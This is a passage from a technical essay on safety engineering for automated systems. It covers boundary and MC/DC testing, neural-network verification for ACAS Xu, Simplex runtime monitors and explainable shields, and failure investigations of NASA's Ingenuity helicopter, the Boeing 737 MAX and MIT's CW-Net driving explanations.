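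Records also become outdated when the product changes. SAE International (2021) gives change management a prominent place in its FMEA standard, and Barsalou calls an FMEA a living document that the team should revise after design changes and customer complaints. Suppose the maker raises the radar brake's maximum operating speed from 20 m/s to 40 m/s. The formula stays the same, but a speed reading that is 10% low now causes an impact at 17.8 m/s instead of 9.1 m/s, and covering a 3% error takes a margin of 6.15 m instead of 1.6 m. If nobody updates the register, the safety case will still list the old margin as sufficient. Boeing similarly failed to update its safety analysis of the 737 MAX to match changes in the flight-control software.

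The team can link each entry to the constants, parts and operating conditions it depends on. A change to the top speed then produces a list of entries to review. Each retraining of the network may change the behaviour behind every entry marked "training data", so the team has to repeat the tests for all of them.

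## Testing the limits and containing failures in operation

Testers can turn most entries in the radar brake's assumption register into tests with a known right answer. The braking formula gives the distance at which the program should act and the speed at which the car will hit the obstacle if an assumption fails. They can therefore check the program and the team's understanding of it at the same time. Figures without a named source are again illustrative.

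### Tests on both sides of each limit

Mistakes in a threshold rule often show only close to the threshold, so testers choose values on each side of it.

| Limit | Just inside | Just outside |
|---|---|---|
| Brake at 29 m or less when driving at 20 m/s | 29.0 m: brakes | 29.1 m: doesn't brake |
| Brake only after three successive echoes | Three echoes: brakes | Two echoes: doesn't brake |
| Accept a radar reading if its test ratio is at most 3.84 (prediction 10.0 m, variance 0.09) | 10.58 m: accepts | 10.60 m: rejects |
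| Warn if the two speed readings differ by more than 3% | 2.9%: no warning | 3.1%: warning |

If a programmer wrote "less than" instead of "at most" in the braking rule, only the test at exactly 29.0 m would fail. Testers also need several speeds, because a program that always used 29 m would pass every test at 20 m/s. For the filter, readings of 9.42 and 9.40 m should give the same results as 10.58 and 10.60 m. A program that didn't square the difference would accept both of the lower readings.

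Other tests break an assumption on purpose. Testers can multiply the speed reading by 0.9 and check that the car hits a soft target at about 9.1 m/s, as predicted in the register. If it hits at 12 m/s, something else is also wrong and the register's account of the failure is incomplete. To simulate radar drift, they can add an error that grows by a centimetre with each reading. According to the FMEA, the filter should miss this drift, so testers have to confirm that the comparison with a second distance sensor catches it.

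Nobody knows where the camera-based network's thresholds are. Testers can tilt a model lorry a few degrees at a time until the network fails to detect it, but the limit they find applies only to that lorry in that light.

### Covering every condition in the code

Testers also need to know whether their tests have exercised the whole program. For level A software, DO-178C requires modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC), which means showing that every condition in a rule can change the outcome by itself.

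Suppose the program should brake if the obstacle is within the limit **and** the radar has received three successive echoes, but a programmer typed **or**.

| Test | Within the limit? | Three echoes? | Correct program | Program with "or" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | Brakes | Brakes |
| 2 | No | Yes | Doesn't brake | Brakes |
| 3 | Yes | No | Doesn't brake | Brakes |
| 4 | No | No | Doesn't brake | Doesn't brake |

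A team that checked only that the rule produces both outcomes could run tests 1 and 4, and the faulty program would pass. MC/DC requires tests 1 and 2, which differ only in the distance, and tests 1 and 3, which differ only in the echoes. Either pair exposes the mistake, and test 4 is unnecessary. For a rule with ten separate conditions joined by "and", MC/DC requires 11 tests, while testing every combination would take 1,024.

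Code coverage measures only how much of the existing code the tests execute. The braking formula has no condition for ice, so a team can reach 100% coverage without testing on ice. Coverage has almost no value for a neural network. The program that runs the network mostly repeats multiplications and additions, so a single image can execute nearly every line. The network's behaviour depends on its weights, which code coverage does not measure.

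### Exact limits for trees and additive models

A team can calculate the most extreme output of some interpretable models without testing them. A decision tree has one output per leaf, so a program can list all the leaves and report the highest value and the conditions that lead to it.

A GAM without pair terms is almost as easy. Each curve depends on its own input, so the highest possible total is the baseline plus the highest point of every curve. Suppose a battery monitor has these curves on the log-odds scale:

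| Term | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | −4.0 | −4.0 |
| Temperature | −1.0 | 2.5 |
| Age | −0.5 | 1.0 |
| Charge | −0.3 | 0.8 |
| Total | −5.8 | 0.3 |

The highest possible total, 0.3, corresponds to a fire risk of 57%, so if the engineers set the alarm to 60%, it can never sound. They can discover this by checking 150 values (50 per curve) instead of trying 125,000 combinations. Ordinary tests might not reveal the mistake for a long time, because healthy batteries shouldn't trigger the alarm.

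The calculation assumes that the inputs can take any combination of values. If the age curve peaks for old batteries and another curve peaks for batteries with few charging cycles, the calculated maximum may describe a battery that is very rare. With pair terms, the temperature that is worst for one term may not be worst for another. Adding the peaks still gives a safe upper limit, but it may be too high. The program has to search the linked inputs together to find the true maximum.

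### Maximum deviation from a trusted model

An extreme output isn't necessarily wrong, so Wei, Nair and colleagues (2022), in *On the Safety of Interpretable Machine Learning*, compare a model with a reference that people already trust. They presented the method at the NeurIPS conference. It looks for

maximum deviation = the largest value of D(*f*(x), *f*₀(x)) for any x in C

Here *f* is the new model, *f*₀ is the reference and D measures the difference between their outputs. The set C should contain every input the model could receive, including unlikely ones such as a body temperature of 27 °C. The reference may be an established medical score, a model that experts have checked, or the previous version of the software.

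If both models are trees, the program only has to compare leaves that overlap. Suppose the old tree gives a battery a fire risk of 10% below 50 °C and 60% above, while the new one gives 15% below 55 °C and 70% above. There are three overlaps:

| Temperature | Old tree | New tree | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 50 °C | 10% | 15% | 5 points |
| 50 to 55 °C | 60% | 15% | 45 points |
| Above 55 °C | 60% | 70% | 10 points |

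The maximum deviation is 45 points. A test set with few batteries between 50 and 55 °C could easily miss it.

To compare a GAM with a tree, the program finds the GAM's highest and lowest output within each leaf of the tree. A random forest is harder to compare because every input falls into one leaf of each tree, and the number of possible leaf combinations is huge. Wei and colleagues can still calculate limits on the deviation without trying every combination. In one experiment, the upper limit fell as the forest grew. For neural networks, they offer only a general search that queries the model repeatedly.

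Wei and colleagues compared an EBM with a decision tree on an income dataset and traced the largest difference mainly to reported capital losses between 1,598 and 1,759 dollars. The EBM's curve had a strange dip there, although people who report such losses usually have high incomes. In a simplified mortgage example, the tree gave a low chance of approval to applicants whose debt payments exceeded 52% of their income, while the EBM gave some of them a higher chance because they had requested a preapproval. An expert might well agree with the tree's prediction. In another group, the tree gave everyone a 65% chance. The EBM seems more sensible there, because it gave a much lower chance to low-income applicants who wanted to borrow more than the property was worth.

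Wei and colleagues therefore treat a large deviation as a reason to investigate, not as a danger in itself. A small deviation doesn't prove that a model is safe, because the two models may share a fault. If a hospital had used the old logistic regression for pneumonia as its reference, the comparison would not have exposed the asthma problem, since both models had learned it.

### ACAS Xu: from a table to neural networks

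ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, is one of the most thoroughly studied safety functions in both readable and black-box form. It belongs to the ACAS X family, which looks up its advice in precomputed decision tables. In the horizontal version, the advice is "clear of conflict" or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. The advice depends on seven values: the other aircraft's distance, direction, heading and speed, the unmanned aircraft's own speed, the time until the two are at the same height, and the previous advice.

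*Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen, 2018) reports that the original collision avoidance table took up hundreds of gigabytes. Engineers reduced it to 120 million situations with five scores each, but it still needed over 2 GB. The aim was a version smaller than about 120 MB, because certified aircraft computers are old and certifying new ones is slow and expensive.

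Julian and colleagues first tried decision trees, but trees of up to 100 MB gave different advice from the table in more than 6% of situations. A 2.4 MB neural network differed in only 2%, although that is still about 2.4 million of the table's entries. It was also 50 times slower than the table, so they replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advice and time to equal height. Together these took up about as much space as the single network and ran slightly faster than the table.

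The final networks also did well in 10 million simulated encounters. The probability of a near mid-air collision was 1.451 in 10,000, compared with 1.472 for the table. If every encounter counts equally, the networks had about 21 fewer near-collisions out of nearly 1,500, which could be chance. They reversed the direction of a turn slightly more often than the table did. Julian and colleagues acknowledge that simulations can't guarantee correct behaviour in every situation and suggest using mathematical proof.

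### What the 2017 verification proved

In *Reluplex* (2017), Katz, Barrett and colleagues attempted such proofs. Each of the 45 networks has 300 internal nodes that use ReLU, a function that passes on positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. If someone fixes which nodes are active, meaning that they pass on their input, the network becomes a linear formula, and well-known methods can find its limits. But 300 nodes allow 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive nodes, about 2 × 10⁹⁰.

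The Reluplex algorithm avoids trying most of them:

1. State the property as a counterexample to look for, such as an intruder straight ahead for which the network advises "clear of conflict".
2. Search for numbers that satisfy the linear parts of the network, and let some ReLU nodes be temporarily inconsistent.
3. Repair the inconsistent nodes one at a time.
4. If a node needs repair five times, consider its active and inactive cases separately.
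5. Stop when the search finds a counterexample or has ruled out every case.

The team checked ten properties, some on many networks and some on one.

| Property | Result | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| For a distant and much slower intruder, the rating of "clear of conflict" never gets worse than a set limit | True for 41 networks, no answer for 4 | 110 hours |
| In similar situations, "clear of conflict" is never the worst-rated advice | True for 1 network, false for 35 | 23 hours |
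| With an intruder directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" (two properties) | True for 42 networks | 11 hours |
| With an intruder close by and approaching from the left, the advice is "strong right" | True for the one tested | 5 hours |
| With a large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | No answer for the one tested | – |
| With a large vertical separation and "weak left" as the previous advice, the network repeats it or advises "clear of conflict" | False for the one tested | 11 hours |
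| Three more properties of single networks | True | 83 hours |

The times add up to about ten days. The team later judged the 35 violations acceptable because the networks tend to repeat their previous advice. The violation after "weak left" was a real disagreement with the table. Simulations had also shown it, and the team planned to retrain that network.

On eight simpler questions about the same networks, the best competing program answered three within four hours each, while Reluplex answered all eight in under two minutes each. However, Reluplex used rounded arithmetic for speed, and according to the paper, its proofs are not guaranteed to be correct even with checks to keep the errors small.

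### Collisions that the proofs did not rule out

All these properties concern a single piece of advice, but a collision depends on a sequence of advice and on how the aircraft move in between. Bak and Tran (2022) analysed the complete sequence in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*. They assumed conditions under which a safe system should at least work: perfect sensors, an aircraft that follows the advice immediately and exactly, and an intruder that flies straight at constant speed.

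The researchers started from near-collisions, in which the aircraft are within 500 feet (150 m) horizontally and at the same height, and worked backwards one second at a time to find earlier situations that would have produced the advice that led there. To keep the number of situations finite, they rounded positions, speeds and headings before running the networks. If a chain reached back to a point outside the system's range, they replayed it with the original networks and no rounding.

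They usually found a collision within a minute. In one collision, the intruder was much faster than the aircraft, and the first turn came too late to help. In another, the aircraft was already moving out of the intruder's path when the networks turned it back into the path. A third took 159 seconds to develop. A few seconds before that collision, the advice switched from "weak left" to "strong right" just as the measured direction of the intruder jumped from −180 to +180 degrees, which are the same direction. Bak and Tran consider this jump a likely cause.

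Random simulation is much worse at finding such cases. When both aircraft were at the same height, 1.5 million simulated encounters produced about 17 near-collisions on average. When the height difference changed, the average was 0.07, or one near-collision in about 21 million encounters.

Bak and Tran also proved that the version with rounded inputs was safe when the aircraft flew at 1,000 to 1,200 feet per second. The proof involved 3.7 million cases and took 32 minutes. At 950 to 1,000 feet per second, that version was not safe. They checked for collisions only once a second, so the proof doesn't cover the moments between checks.

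### What the table made easy

The Reluplex questions would have been easy to answer for the table. The program uses the nearest entry for any exact measurement, so checking every entry covers every such input. At a million entries a second, checking all 120 million takes two minutes, compared with the ten days of computing for the networks. An engineer can also correct one bad entry without changing the others, whereas retraining a network may alter its advice anywhere.

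Even so, the table doesn't fully explain every piece of advice. Sensors are imperfect, so ACAS Xu averages the scores for several positions the intruder might be in. Suppose the intruder is equally likely to be slightly to the left or slightly to the right, and higher scores are better.

| Intruder's position | Turn left | Turn right | Clear of conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly left | 0 | 10 | 9 |
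| Slightly right | 10 | 0 | 9 |
| Average | 5 | 5 | 9 |

Both entries recommend a turn, but their average recommends none. An engineer who checked every entry separately would miss this.

Collisions are no easier to find by reading the table than by reading the networks, because they depend on a long chain of entries and on the motion of two aircraft. Bak and Tran analysed only the networks, so they don't show whether the table would have caused the same collisions. It probably would have in the first case, where the problem was the range at which the system starts working.

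Rounding the inputs also narrows the difference between tables and networks, because the network then "behaves like a large lookup table", as Bak and Tran put it. Engineers can list its answers without understanding its weights. Listing them is practical for five or six measurements but infeasible for camera images.

### Neural network verification in 2025 and 2026

Researchers compare verification programs in an annual competition. In 2025, eight teams took part, with 16 sets of problems in the main track and nine in a second one, according to Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The 2026 winner, α,β-CROWN, calculates upper and lower limits for the numbers in each layer of a network. If these are too far apart to settle the question, it splits the problem into smaller ones. It runs on graphics processors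 and can handle many kinds of network, including the transformers used in language models.

The problems in the 2026 competition included image classifiers and still included ACAS Xu. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) still call neural network verification "an open problem" in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*.

The organisers also had to tighten the rules on rounding errors. They had previously accepted counterexamples that violated a property only within a small tolerance, so one program could prove a property while another reported a counterexample to it, and both could count as correct. In 2026, a counterexample could overrule another program's proof only if it met the exact conditions. Ladner and colleagues note that results extremely close to a boundary can still change with the details of the computer's arithmetic.

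For emergency braking, the bigger obstacle is stating what to prove. In a typical competition problem, a verifier checks whether any small change to the pixels of one image would alter the network's answer. A team can prove that none would for 10,000 photographs of pedestrians, but those proofs don't cover the next pedestrian the car meets. To prove that a network brakes for every pedestrian, someone would have to define mathematically which images contain one, and engineers use a network largely because they can't write that definition.

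### A complex controller with a simple backup

If a team can't prove that a network is safe, it can limit the damage from the network's mistakes. In the Simplex design, a complex controller normally runs the system, a simple controller can bring it to safety, and a monitor switches from the complex controller to the simple one.

The monitor must switch control while the simple controller can still succeed. Suppose a network drives a car at 20 m/s and the radar brake is the backup. The brake needs 29 m to stop the car, and if the monitor checks the distance ten times a second, the car may travel another 2 m before the next check. The monitor should therefore switch at 31 m, or at 31.8 m if the network is accelerating at 3 m/s², since the higher speed raises the distance needed. The monitor has to account for where the network could take the car before the next check, as well as where the car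 is now.

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, built two such systems. The first balances a pendulum upright on a rotating arm. A small neural network normally controls the motor, and the backup is a classical control law that multiplies two angles and two angular speeds by fixed numbers. From the same four values, collected in x, the monitor computes an instability index

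xᵀPx

where P is a table of constants. The engineers chose P so that the backup should be able to recover the pendulum whenever the index is below 1. The monitor switches to the backup when the index reaches 1 and returns control to the network only when it has fallen below 0.1. With a single limit for both, the two controllers could keep taking over from each other. When someone pushed the pendulum hard, the network made it less stable, and the backup recovered it.

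The second system is a rover that drives along a corridor at up to 3 m/s. Its monitor measures the distance to obstacles with lidar and defines three zones. It limits the speed to 1.5 m/s in the outermost zone and 1 m/s in the next, and stops the rover in the innermost. The network and the monitor run in isolated sections of the same computer, and only the monitor's section controls the motors.

The rover stopped in time when the researchers drove it towards a wall at nearly full speed. When they threw a cardboard box in front of it, the monitor triggered a stop within a tenth of a second. They also simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands. It began to weave, probably because the network had never driven so fast in training, but the speed limits kept the rover from hitting the walls.

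These tests show that the design works on two small machines, but they don't measure how often it would fail. Nesti and colleagues also left out the look-ahead check for the pendulum because their computer had little processing time to spare and the problem never occurred in their tests. They acknowledge that guaranteeing stability requires such a check. Their reasons for omitting it would not be enough for a product with a strict failure-rate target, because a test without failures proves little about rare ones.

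### Shields that state why an action was blocked

A shield is a more detailed kind of monitor. It checks each available action and blocks the ones that are too risky, leaving the network to choose among the rest. To calculate the risk, engineers need a model of what each action may lead to:

risk of an action = sum of (probability of each next situation × its risk)

The risk of the next situation is calculated as if the system takes the safest actions from then on. If an action leads to a situation with a 1% risk nine times out of ten, and otherwise to one with a 50% risk, the action's risk is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 50% = 5.9%. A shield with a 5% limit therefore blocks it.

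Shields are usually large tables, and a user whose command is blocked can't learn much from an entry that contains only "not allowed". *Explainably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Rieder, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives the reason in three steps. In its example, a vehicle is 4 m from an obstacle and the proposed action is to keep its speed.

1. A first decision tree classifies the situation as critical, because the obstacle is between 3 and 10 m away.
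2. A second tree shows that only braking is allowed, because the obstacle is less than 5 m away.
3. A diagram of possible outcomes shows that if the vehicle keeps its speed now, it will hit the obstacle even if it brakes at the next step.

In tests on a simulated motorway, the trees had far fewer nodes than the shield had table entries.

| Motorway | Shield | One tree for everything | First tree | Second tree, on average |
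|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two lanes, fixed speed | 358 | 7 | 7 | 3 |
| Two lanes, variable speed | 3,553 | 113 | 9 | 33 |
| Three lanes, fixed speed | 8,355 | 18 | 17 | 2.5 |
| Three lanes, variable speed | 232,216 | 555 | 57 | 45 |

Splitting the explanation helps most in the complicated cases. At a fixed speed, a single tree would do just as well.

Unlike most post-hoc explanations, the first tree classifies every situation exactly as the shield does, so an investigator can rely on it to find out why the shield acted. It doesn't explain why the network chose the blocked action, and it is only as accurate as the engineers' model of the world. If the engineers assumed dry roads, the tree will give a clear but wrong reason for allowing a car to keep its speed on ice. Rieder and colleagues measured only the size of the trees and haven't yet tested whether people understand them.

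### Monitors that share a sensor

A monitor can't correct a measurement it depends on. On the rover, the same lidar supplies distances to both the network and the monitor, and the camera is used only to detect a code at the end of the corridor. If the lidar overestimates the distance to the wall by 3 m, the network drives the rover towards the wall and the monitor doesn't stop it. Nesti and colleagues reasonably chose lidar because it measures distance more precisely than a camera, but their monitor protects against errors in the network, not in the lidar.

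The remedy is to give the monitor its own sensor, just as two brake channels that share a power supply should each get their own. A bumper switch would be enough for a slow rover. A car at 20 m/s needs a second sensor that can detect obstacles at least 31 m ahead and doesn't fail in the same weather as the first.

### Switching when nothing is wrong

Even a very reliable monitor can often act needlessly because it checks so frequently. A car's monitor that runs ten checks a second makes 36,000 an hour. If one check in a million gives a false alarm, the car brakes for no reason about every 28 hours. Requiring three alarms in a row would prevent most of this needless braking, but the monitor would have to switch earlier to allow for the wait, as with the three radar echoes.

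Nesti and colleagues faced the same trade-off. Their corridor was only about 2 m wide, and large zones at the rover's sides would have caused many false stops, so they made those zones smaller than caution would suggest. They justified this by the network's normal top speed of 1 m/s. That justification no longer held in the simulated attack, where the network could command 2 m/s, although the rover didn't crash.

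The team should record every switch to the backup and investigate it like a failure, even when it was justified. A justified switch means that the main controller was about to fail, and a good backup can hide this, as the emergency brake of one robotaxi did.

### When the fallback is unsafe

Rieder and colleagues call a situation "dangerous" if every available action exceeds the risk limit. Their shield then allows the least risky one. A car is in this position if it has a stationary obstacle 20 m ahead and a lorry close behind. It will hit the obstacle if it brakes late, and the lorry will hit it if it brakes hard. No fallback can prevent a collision at that point, so the monitor has to act earlier to keep a larger gap.

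Other fallbacks are safe only under conditions that nobody wrote down. The rover's zones came from experiments on one slippery floor, and on a more slippery floor it might slide into the wall with its wheels locked. Doing nothing can also be the wrong default. In ACAS Xu, "clear of conflict" leaves the aircraft free to turn, possibly into the intruder's path. Bak and Tran suggest adding "do not turn" as an option. Collision avoidance is a backup for pilots and air traffic control, but in the case where it turned the aircraft back towards the intruder, the aircraft would have been safer without it.

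For a car, the usual fallback is to stop, which is dangerous on a railway crossing or just beyond a blind bend on a motorway. Engineers could program the car to continue slowly until it reaches a safer place. But the fallback would then need to recognise rails, bends and hard shoulders, probably with another neural network, and it would no longer be the simple controller that the team could verify. It may be better for the operating conditions to exclude roads where a plain stop is too dangerous.

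## Finding the cause after a failure

When a monitor has stopped the car, or the car has crashed despite the monitor, the team has to find the cause before repairing anything. If the software is readable, the team can trace the calculation from the sensors to the command and look for the step that went wrong. As before, figures without a named source are illustrative.

1. Preserve the logs before anyone restarts or updates the system.
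2. Replay the recorded inputs through the same version of the software, and check that the output is the same.
3. Follow the calculation forwards from the inputs to the first intermediate value that was wrong.
4. Find the assumption behind that value in the assumption register.
5. Change one thing.
6. Rerun the failure, then the recordings of drives that went well.

Take the crash in which the car in front swerved away and revealed a stationary vehicle 35 m ahead. The car with the radar brake was doing 20 m/s and hit the vehicle at 8 m/s. Its recorder shows this:

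| Time | Radar reading | Filter | Distance the braking rule used | Command |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 s | 35 m | Rejects the reading | To the car that had left | None |
| 0.3 s | 29 m | Rejects the fourth reading | To the car that had left | None |
| 0.5 s | 25 m | Restarts after five rejections | 25 m | Brake |

The first wrong value is the filter's estimate at 0.0 s, when the program discarded a correct radar reading because the engineers had assumed that the distance never jumps. The radar readings were right, and the braking rule gave the right command for the distance it received. Someone who works backwards from the crash may still blame the braking rule, because they will first notice that the car braked at 25 m instead of 29 m. If the team lets the filter restart after three rejections and replays the recording, the program brakes at 0.3 s, with 29 m to go.

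The replay can't confirm that the car stops. The 25 m distance recorded at 0.5 s comes from a car that hadn't braked. Once the repaired program acts differently, the rest of the recording no longer matches what would have happened, so the team needs a simulator or a test track.

### What to record

The procedure fails at the first step if the recorder left something out.

| Record | Problem if it is missing |
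|---|---|
| Raw sensor readings, with the time of measurement and the time of arrival | Nobody can tell a wrong reading from a late one |
| The filter's estimate, variance and rejection count | A replay that starts in the middle of a drive gives different results |
| Software version, constants and random seed | The team may replay a different program |
| Commands, and how the brakes responded | A weak brake is easy to confuse with a weak command |
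| Every switch to the backup | Nobody notices that the main controller was failing |
| One independent measurement, such as satellite position | A steady error in a sensor looks like a correct reading |

Recording twenty eight-byte numbers ten times a second for the radar brake takes less than 6 MB of storage an hour. Recording uncompressed black-and-white images of 640 by 480 pixels 30 times a second takes 33 GB an hour. A camera-based system may therefore keep only the last minute of images and save them when the car brakes hard. Those images would not show a fault that began five minutes earlier.

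### A lost image on Mars

NASA's Mars helicopter Ingenuity nearly crashed on its sixth flight, on 22 May 2021. NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly* describes how the helicopter estimated its motion from accelerations and rotation rates, and adjusted its controls 500 times a second. Small errors in such an estimate add up, so the software corrected them using pictures from a downward-looking camera, which took 30 a second. For each picture, the software used the timestamp to predict where known features on the ground should appear, and treated any difference between their predicted and actual positions as an error in its motion estimate.

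About 54 seconds into the flight, a glitch dropped one image and gave every later image the wrong timestamp. The helicopter began to tilt back and forth, by more than 20 degrees at times, and its power consumption spiked.

A rough calculation shows how a timing error can do this. Suppose each timestamp was off by one frame, a thirtieth of a second. At 4 m/s the helicopter covers 13 cm in that time, so every feature appears 13 cm from its predicted position. The software then corrects its position, speed and tilt for an error that doesn't exist, and the controls respond. Tilting also moves the picture, so the helicopter was probably reacting to its own movements. At a height of 10 m, a tilt of 20 degrees a second shifts the view by another 12 cm per frame, which changes the size of the next false error and the correction it produces.

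An investigator who works forwards from the inputs finds that the first wrong value is the timestamp, which was wrongly assumed to match the moment the camera took the picture. One who began with the tilting and the power spikes might have suspected wind or a damaged rotor instead.

Ingenuity still landed within about 5 m of its target. Its designers had given the controller a wide stability margin, which allows for timing errors, and its rotors, actuators and power supply handled the extra load. The software also stopped using camera images during the last part of the descent. Engineers had designed it this way to keep the motion estimate smooth near the ground, but it also removed the wrong timestamps from the calculation when they were most dangerous. The helicopter stopped oscillating and levelled out before touching down.

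The team suspected that the separate colour camera had caused the missing image, because capturing a 13-megapixel picture put a heavy load on the processor. Space Explored's *Mars helicopter Ingenuity completes 9th flight over Fourth of July weekend* (2021) reports that the team stopped taking colour images while the problem remained unsolved. NASA also planned to update a large part of the navigation computer's software to deal with the timing fault.

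Leaving out the colour images was a sensible precaution but a weak test of the suspected cause. If the glitch affected one flight in six, three flights in a row would go well 58% of the time without any repair. Deliberately loading the processor in a copy on the ground would be a better test.

### A known limit and a lost helicopter

Ingenuity's designers had also assumed flat ground. Over a slope, the software could mistake a change in the terrain for a movement of the helicopter. Joshua Anderson, who led the helicopter's operations, describes an update that corrected this with elevation maps of the crater. The team first tried it on Flight 34, which was deliberately simple. A register of assumptions is supposed to work this way, with engineers replacing a known assumption and testing the replacement in easy conditions.

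The designers of the Mars helicopter Ingenuity had assumed that the ground would have pebbles or other texture for its tracker to follow. On 18 January 2024, Ingenuity took off on its 72nd flight, a short vertical hop among nearly featureless sand ripples. According to JPL's *NASA Performs First Aircraft Accident Investigation on Another World* (2024), the helicopter climbed to 12 m and began its descent after 19 seconds. At about 20 seconds the tracker could no longer find enough features. By 32 seconds the helicopter was on the ground and out of contact, and all four rotor blades had snapped.

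Investigators at JPL, the NASA laboratory that built the Ingenuity helicopter, think the software misjudged its horizontal speed, so it landed while moving sideways. The impact on a slope then tilted it so abruptly that the blades broke under the load. They consider this the most likely of several scenarios. Håvard Grip, Ingenuity's first pilot, points out that the investigators had no black box or eyewitnesses.

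Part of the sequence is still uncertain. According to SpaceNews, project officials at first thought the blades had struck the ground, but dropped that idea after analysing where they broke. Grip also said that fatigue, or unseen damage from the previous flight, might have broken the blades just before the landing. The investigators recommended better navigation over terrain with few visible features and more robust handling of telemetry when something goes wrong. These changes would help with the gaps in the explanation.

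The tracker had already begun to have trouble on Flight 70. On Flight 71 it triggered an emergency landing, and the helicopter touched down with a sideways speed of about 2.5 m/s, five times what the landing gear was designed for. Flight 72 was meant to help the controllers work out where it had landed.

The team could explain the loss of Ingenuity quite well. It had known the limit and had seen the helicopter reach it on the previous flight, but this did not prevent the loss. The team may not have had a good alternative, since Ingenuity was already among the ripples and any flight would have started over them. The original plan had been five flights over easier ground. A diagnosis made after Flight 71 could have helped only if it had led to a different tracker or a decision not to fly.

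### The Boeing 737 MAX

The two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. Both involved MCAS, software with a control law short enough to explain in a paragraph. When a pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up and the angle between the wing and the oncoming air was too high, MCAS moved the horizontal tail to push the nose down. It moved the tail at 0.27 degrees a second and by up to 2.5 degrees, which takes about nine seconds. If the pilot moved the tail back and the angle still read too high, MCAS acted again five seconds later. It used only one of the aircraft's two angle sensors at a time.

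Indonesia's National Transportation Safety Committee found in its 2019 final report on the first crash, Lion Air Flight 610, that the sensor read about 21 degrees too high because a repair shop had calibrated it wrongly. MCAS pushed the nose down more than 20 times. The crew of the previous flight had the same fault and landed safely after switching off the tail's electric motor, but they left important details out of the aircraft's log, so the next crew didn't know about them.

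Anyone who read the control law could have asked what would happen if the one sensor was wrong. The US National Transportation Safety Board reported in 2019 that Boeing had considered unwanted activation and rated it "major", two levels below catastrophic, on the assumption that pilots would recognise it and respond correctly. Boeing checked this assumption in a simulator by moving the tail, but didn't simulate the sensor fault that would cause the movement. The pilots in the simulator therefore didn't have to deal with the stall warning that shakes the control column, or the speed and altitude alerts, that a wrong angle reading also sets off.

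A 2020 report by the House of Representatives' transportation committee described a Boeing test pilot who took more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and found the result catastrophic. Official guidance assumed that pilots would respond in four seconds. MCAS moves the tail about 1.1 degrees in four seconds and the full 2.5 degrees in ten. Boeing had raised the maximum from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees during development, but its safety analysis did not reflect the change.

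The accident was easy to reconstruct because the code was readable, but the mistake was an assumption the engineers had made about people, which was not written anywhere in the code.

The diagnosis also came early enough to act on, but it didn't prevent the second crash. Within weeks of the first, the FAA had told airlines how pilots should respond to the fault. In December 2018 the FAA estimated that, without a repair, the fleet might have about 15 more fatal crashes over its life. Boeing was working on new software when Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed the following March. Its left sensor had read about 75 degrees while the right one read about 15. Investigators still disagree about what broke the sensor. In their final report, Ethiopian investigators blamed an electrical fault, while the American board thinks an object, probably a bird, hit it.

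The repaired software compares the two sensors and switches MCAS off for the rest of the flight if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. MCAS also acts only once each time the angle rises too high, and pilots can always overpower it with the control column. An engineer can quickly check the first change against both accidents, because the sensors differed by about 21 and 60 degrees. Even so, the aircraft stayed grounded for 20 months while regulators reviewed the changes and the related training.

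### A car that stopped for the wrong reason

With a neural network, the procedure usually fails at the third step. Most of the numbers inside the network have no known right value, so the team can't pick out the first wrong one.

Researchers at MIT and the driverless-car company Motional have built a system called a Concept-Wrapper Network, or CW-Net, that gives some of the numbers a meaning. Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues published it in *Nature* on 2 September 2026 as *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*.

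Researchers trained CW-Net on 130 million driving scenes labeled with several concepts, such as "close to cyclist" or "approaching stopped vehicle", according to MIT News' *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*. They then inserted it in the middle of the network that plans the car's path. CW-Net turns the planner's internal numbers into concepts, which the last part of the planner has to use. That part scores the possible trajectories, according to The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*. A display in the car shows the same concepts.

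The researchers also trained the system to imitate the original planner's driving. In *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car*, Tomov (2026) reports that its driving performance differed from that of leading planners by less than 1%. Momchil Tomov works at Motional and is one of the paper's senior authors.

Researchers tested CW-Net in a Motional robotaxi with a safety driver, on a private track and on public roads around Las Vegas. The car used an older experimental planner with known gaps. Once, it kept stopping near a traffic cone. The safety driver blamed the cone, but the car still stopped after the researchers removed it. The display showed "approaching stopped vehicle", although no vehicle was there.

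The cyclist case is more worrying. The car stopped reliably whenever it approached a cyclist, and the safety driver assumed that the planner was responding to the cyclist. CW-Net's concepts showed that the planner had actually chosen a path that would have led to a collision, and that the car stopped only because its emergency braking cut in when it got too close. Once the safety driver knew this, they could slow down or take over earlier.

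The two published accounts differ on whether the car detected the cyclist, which affects how engineers could repair it. MIT News writes that the model wasn't properly configured to detect the cyclist. Tomov writes that the car did detect the cyclist, but that the planner didn't base its decisions on this. If Tomov is right, engineers could add a rule that slows the car whenever it detects a cyclist, but the rule wouldn't work if the car had failed to detect the cyclist in the first place.

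In larger online studies with real traffic situations from Las Vegas, the explanations also significantly improved people's predictions of what the car would do, but this is evidence about passengers and drivers. For an accident investigation, CW-Net seems to solve about half the problem. It supplies an intermediate value with a known right answer, so an investigator can see that "approaching stopped vehicle" was wrong. The step before that, from the images to the concept, is still a neural network. Tomov attributes the imaginary vehicle to the planner's past training data. This is plausible, but training data is also what filled the "cause" column when the team tried to write an FMEA for a network.

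The display can show only concepts that someone has labelled, though MIT News mentions adding more as future work. CW-Net's explanations are faithful to the modified planner that contains it. The original planner may behave differently in a particular crash, even if its average performance differs by less than 1%. Investigators can therefore rely on the concepts only if the modified planner was driving.

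### Which obstacles caused the crash

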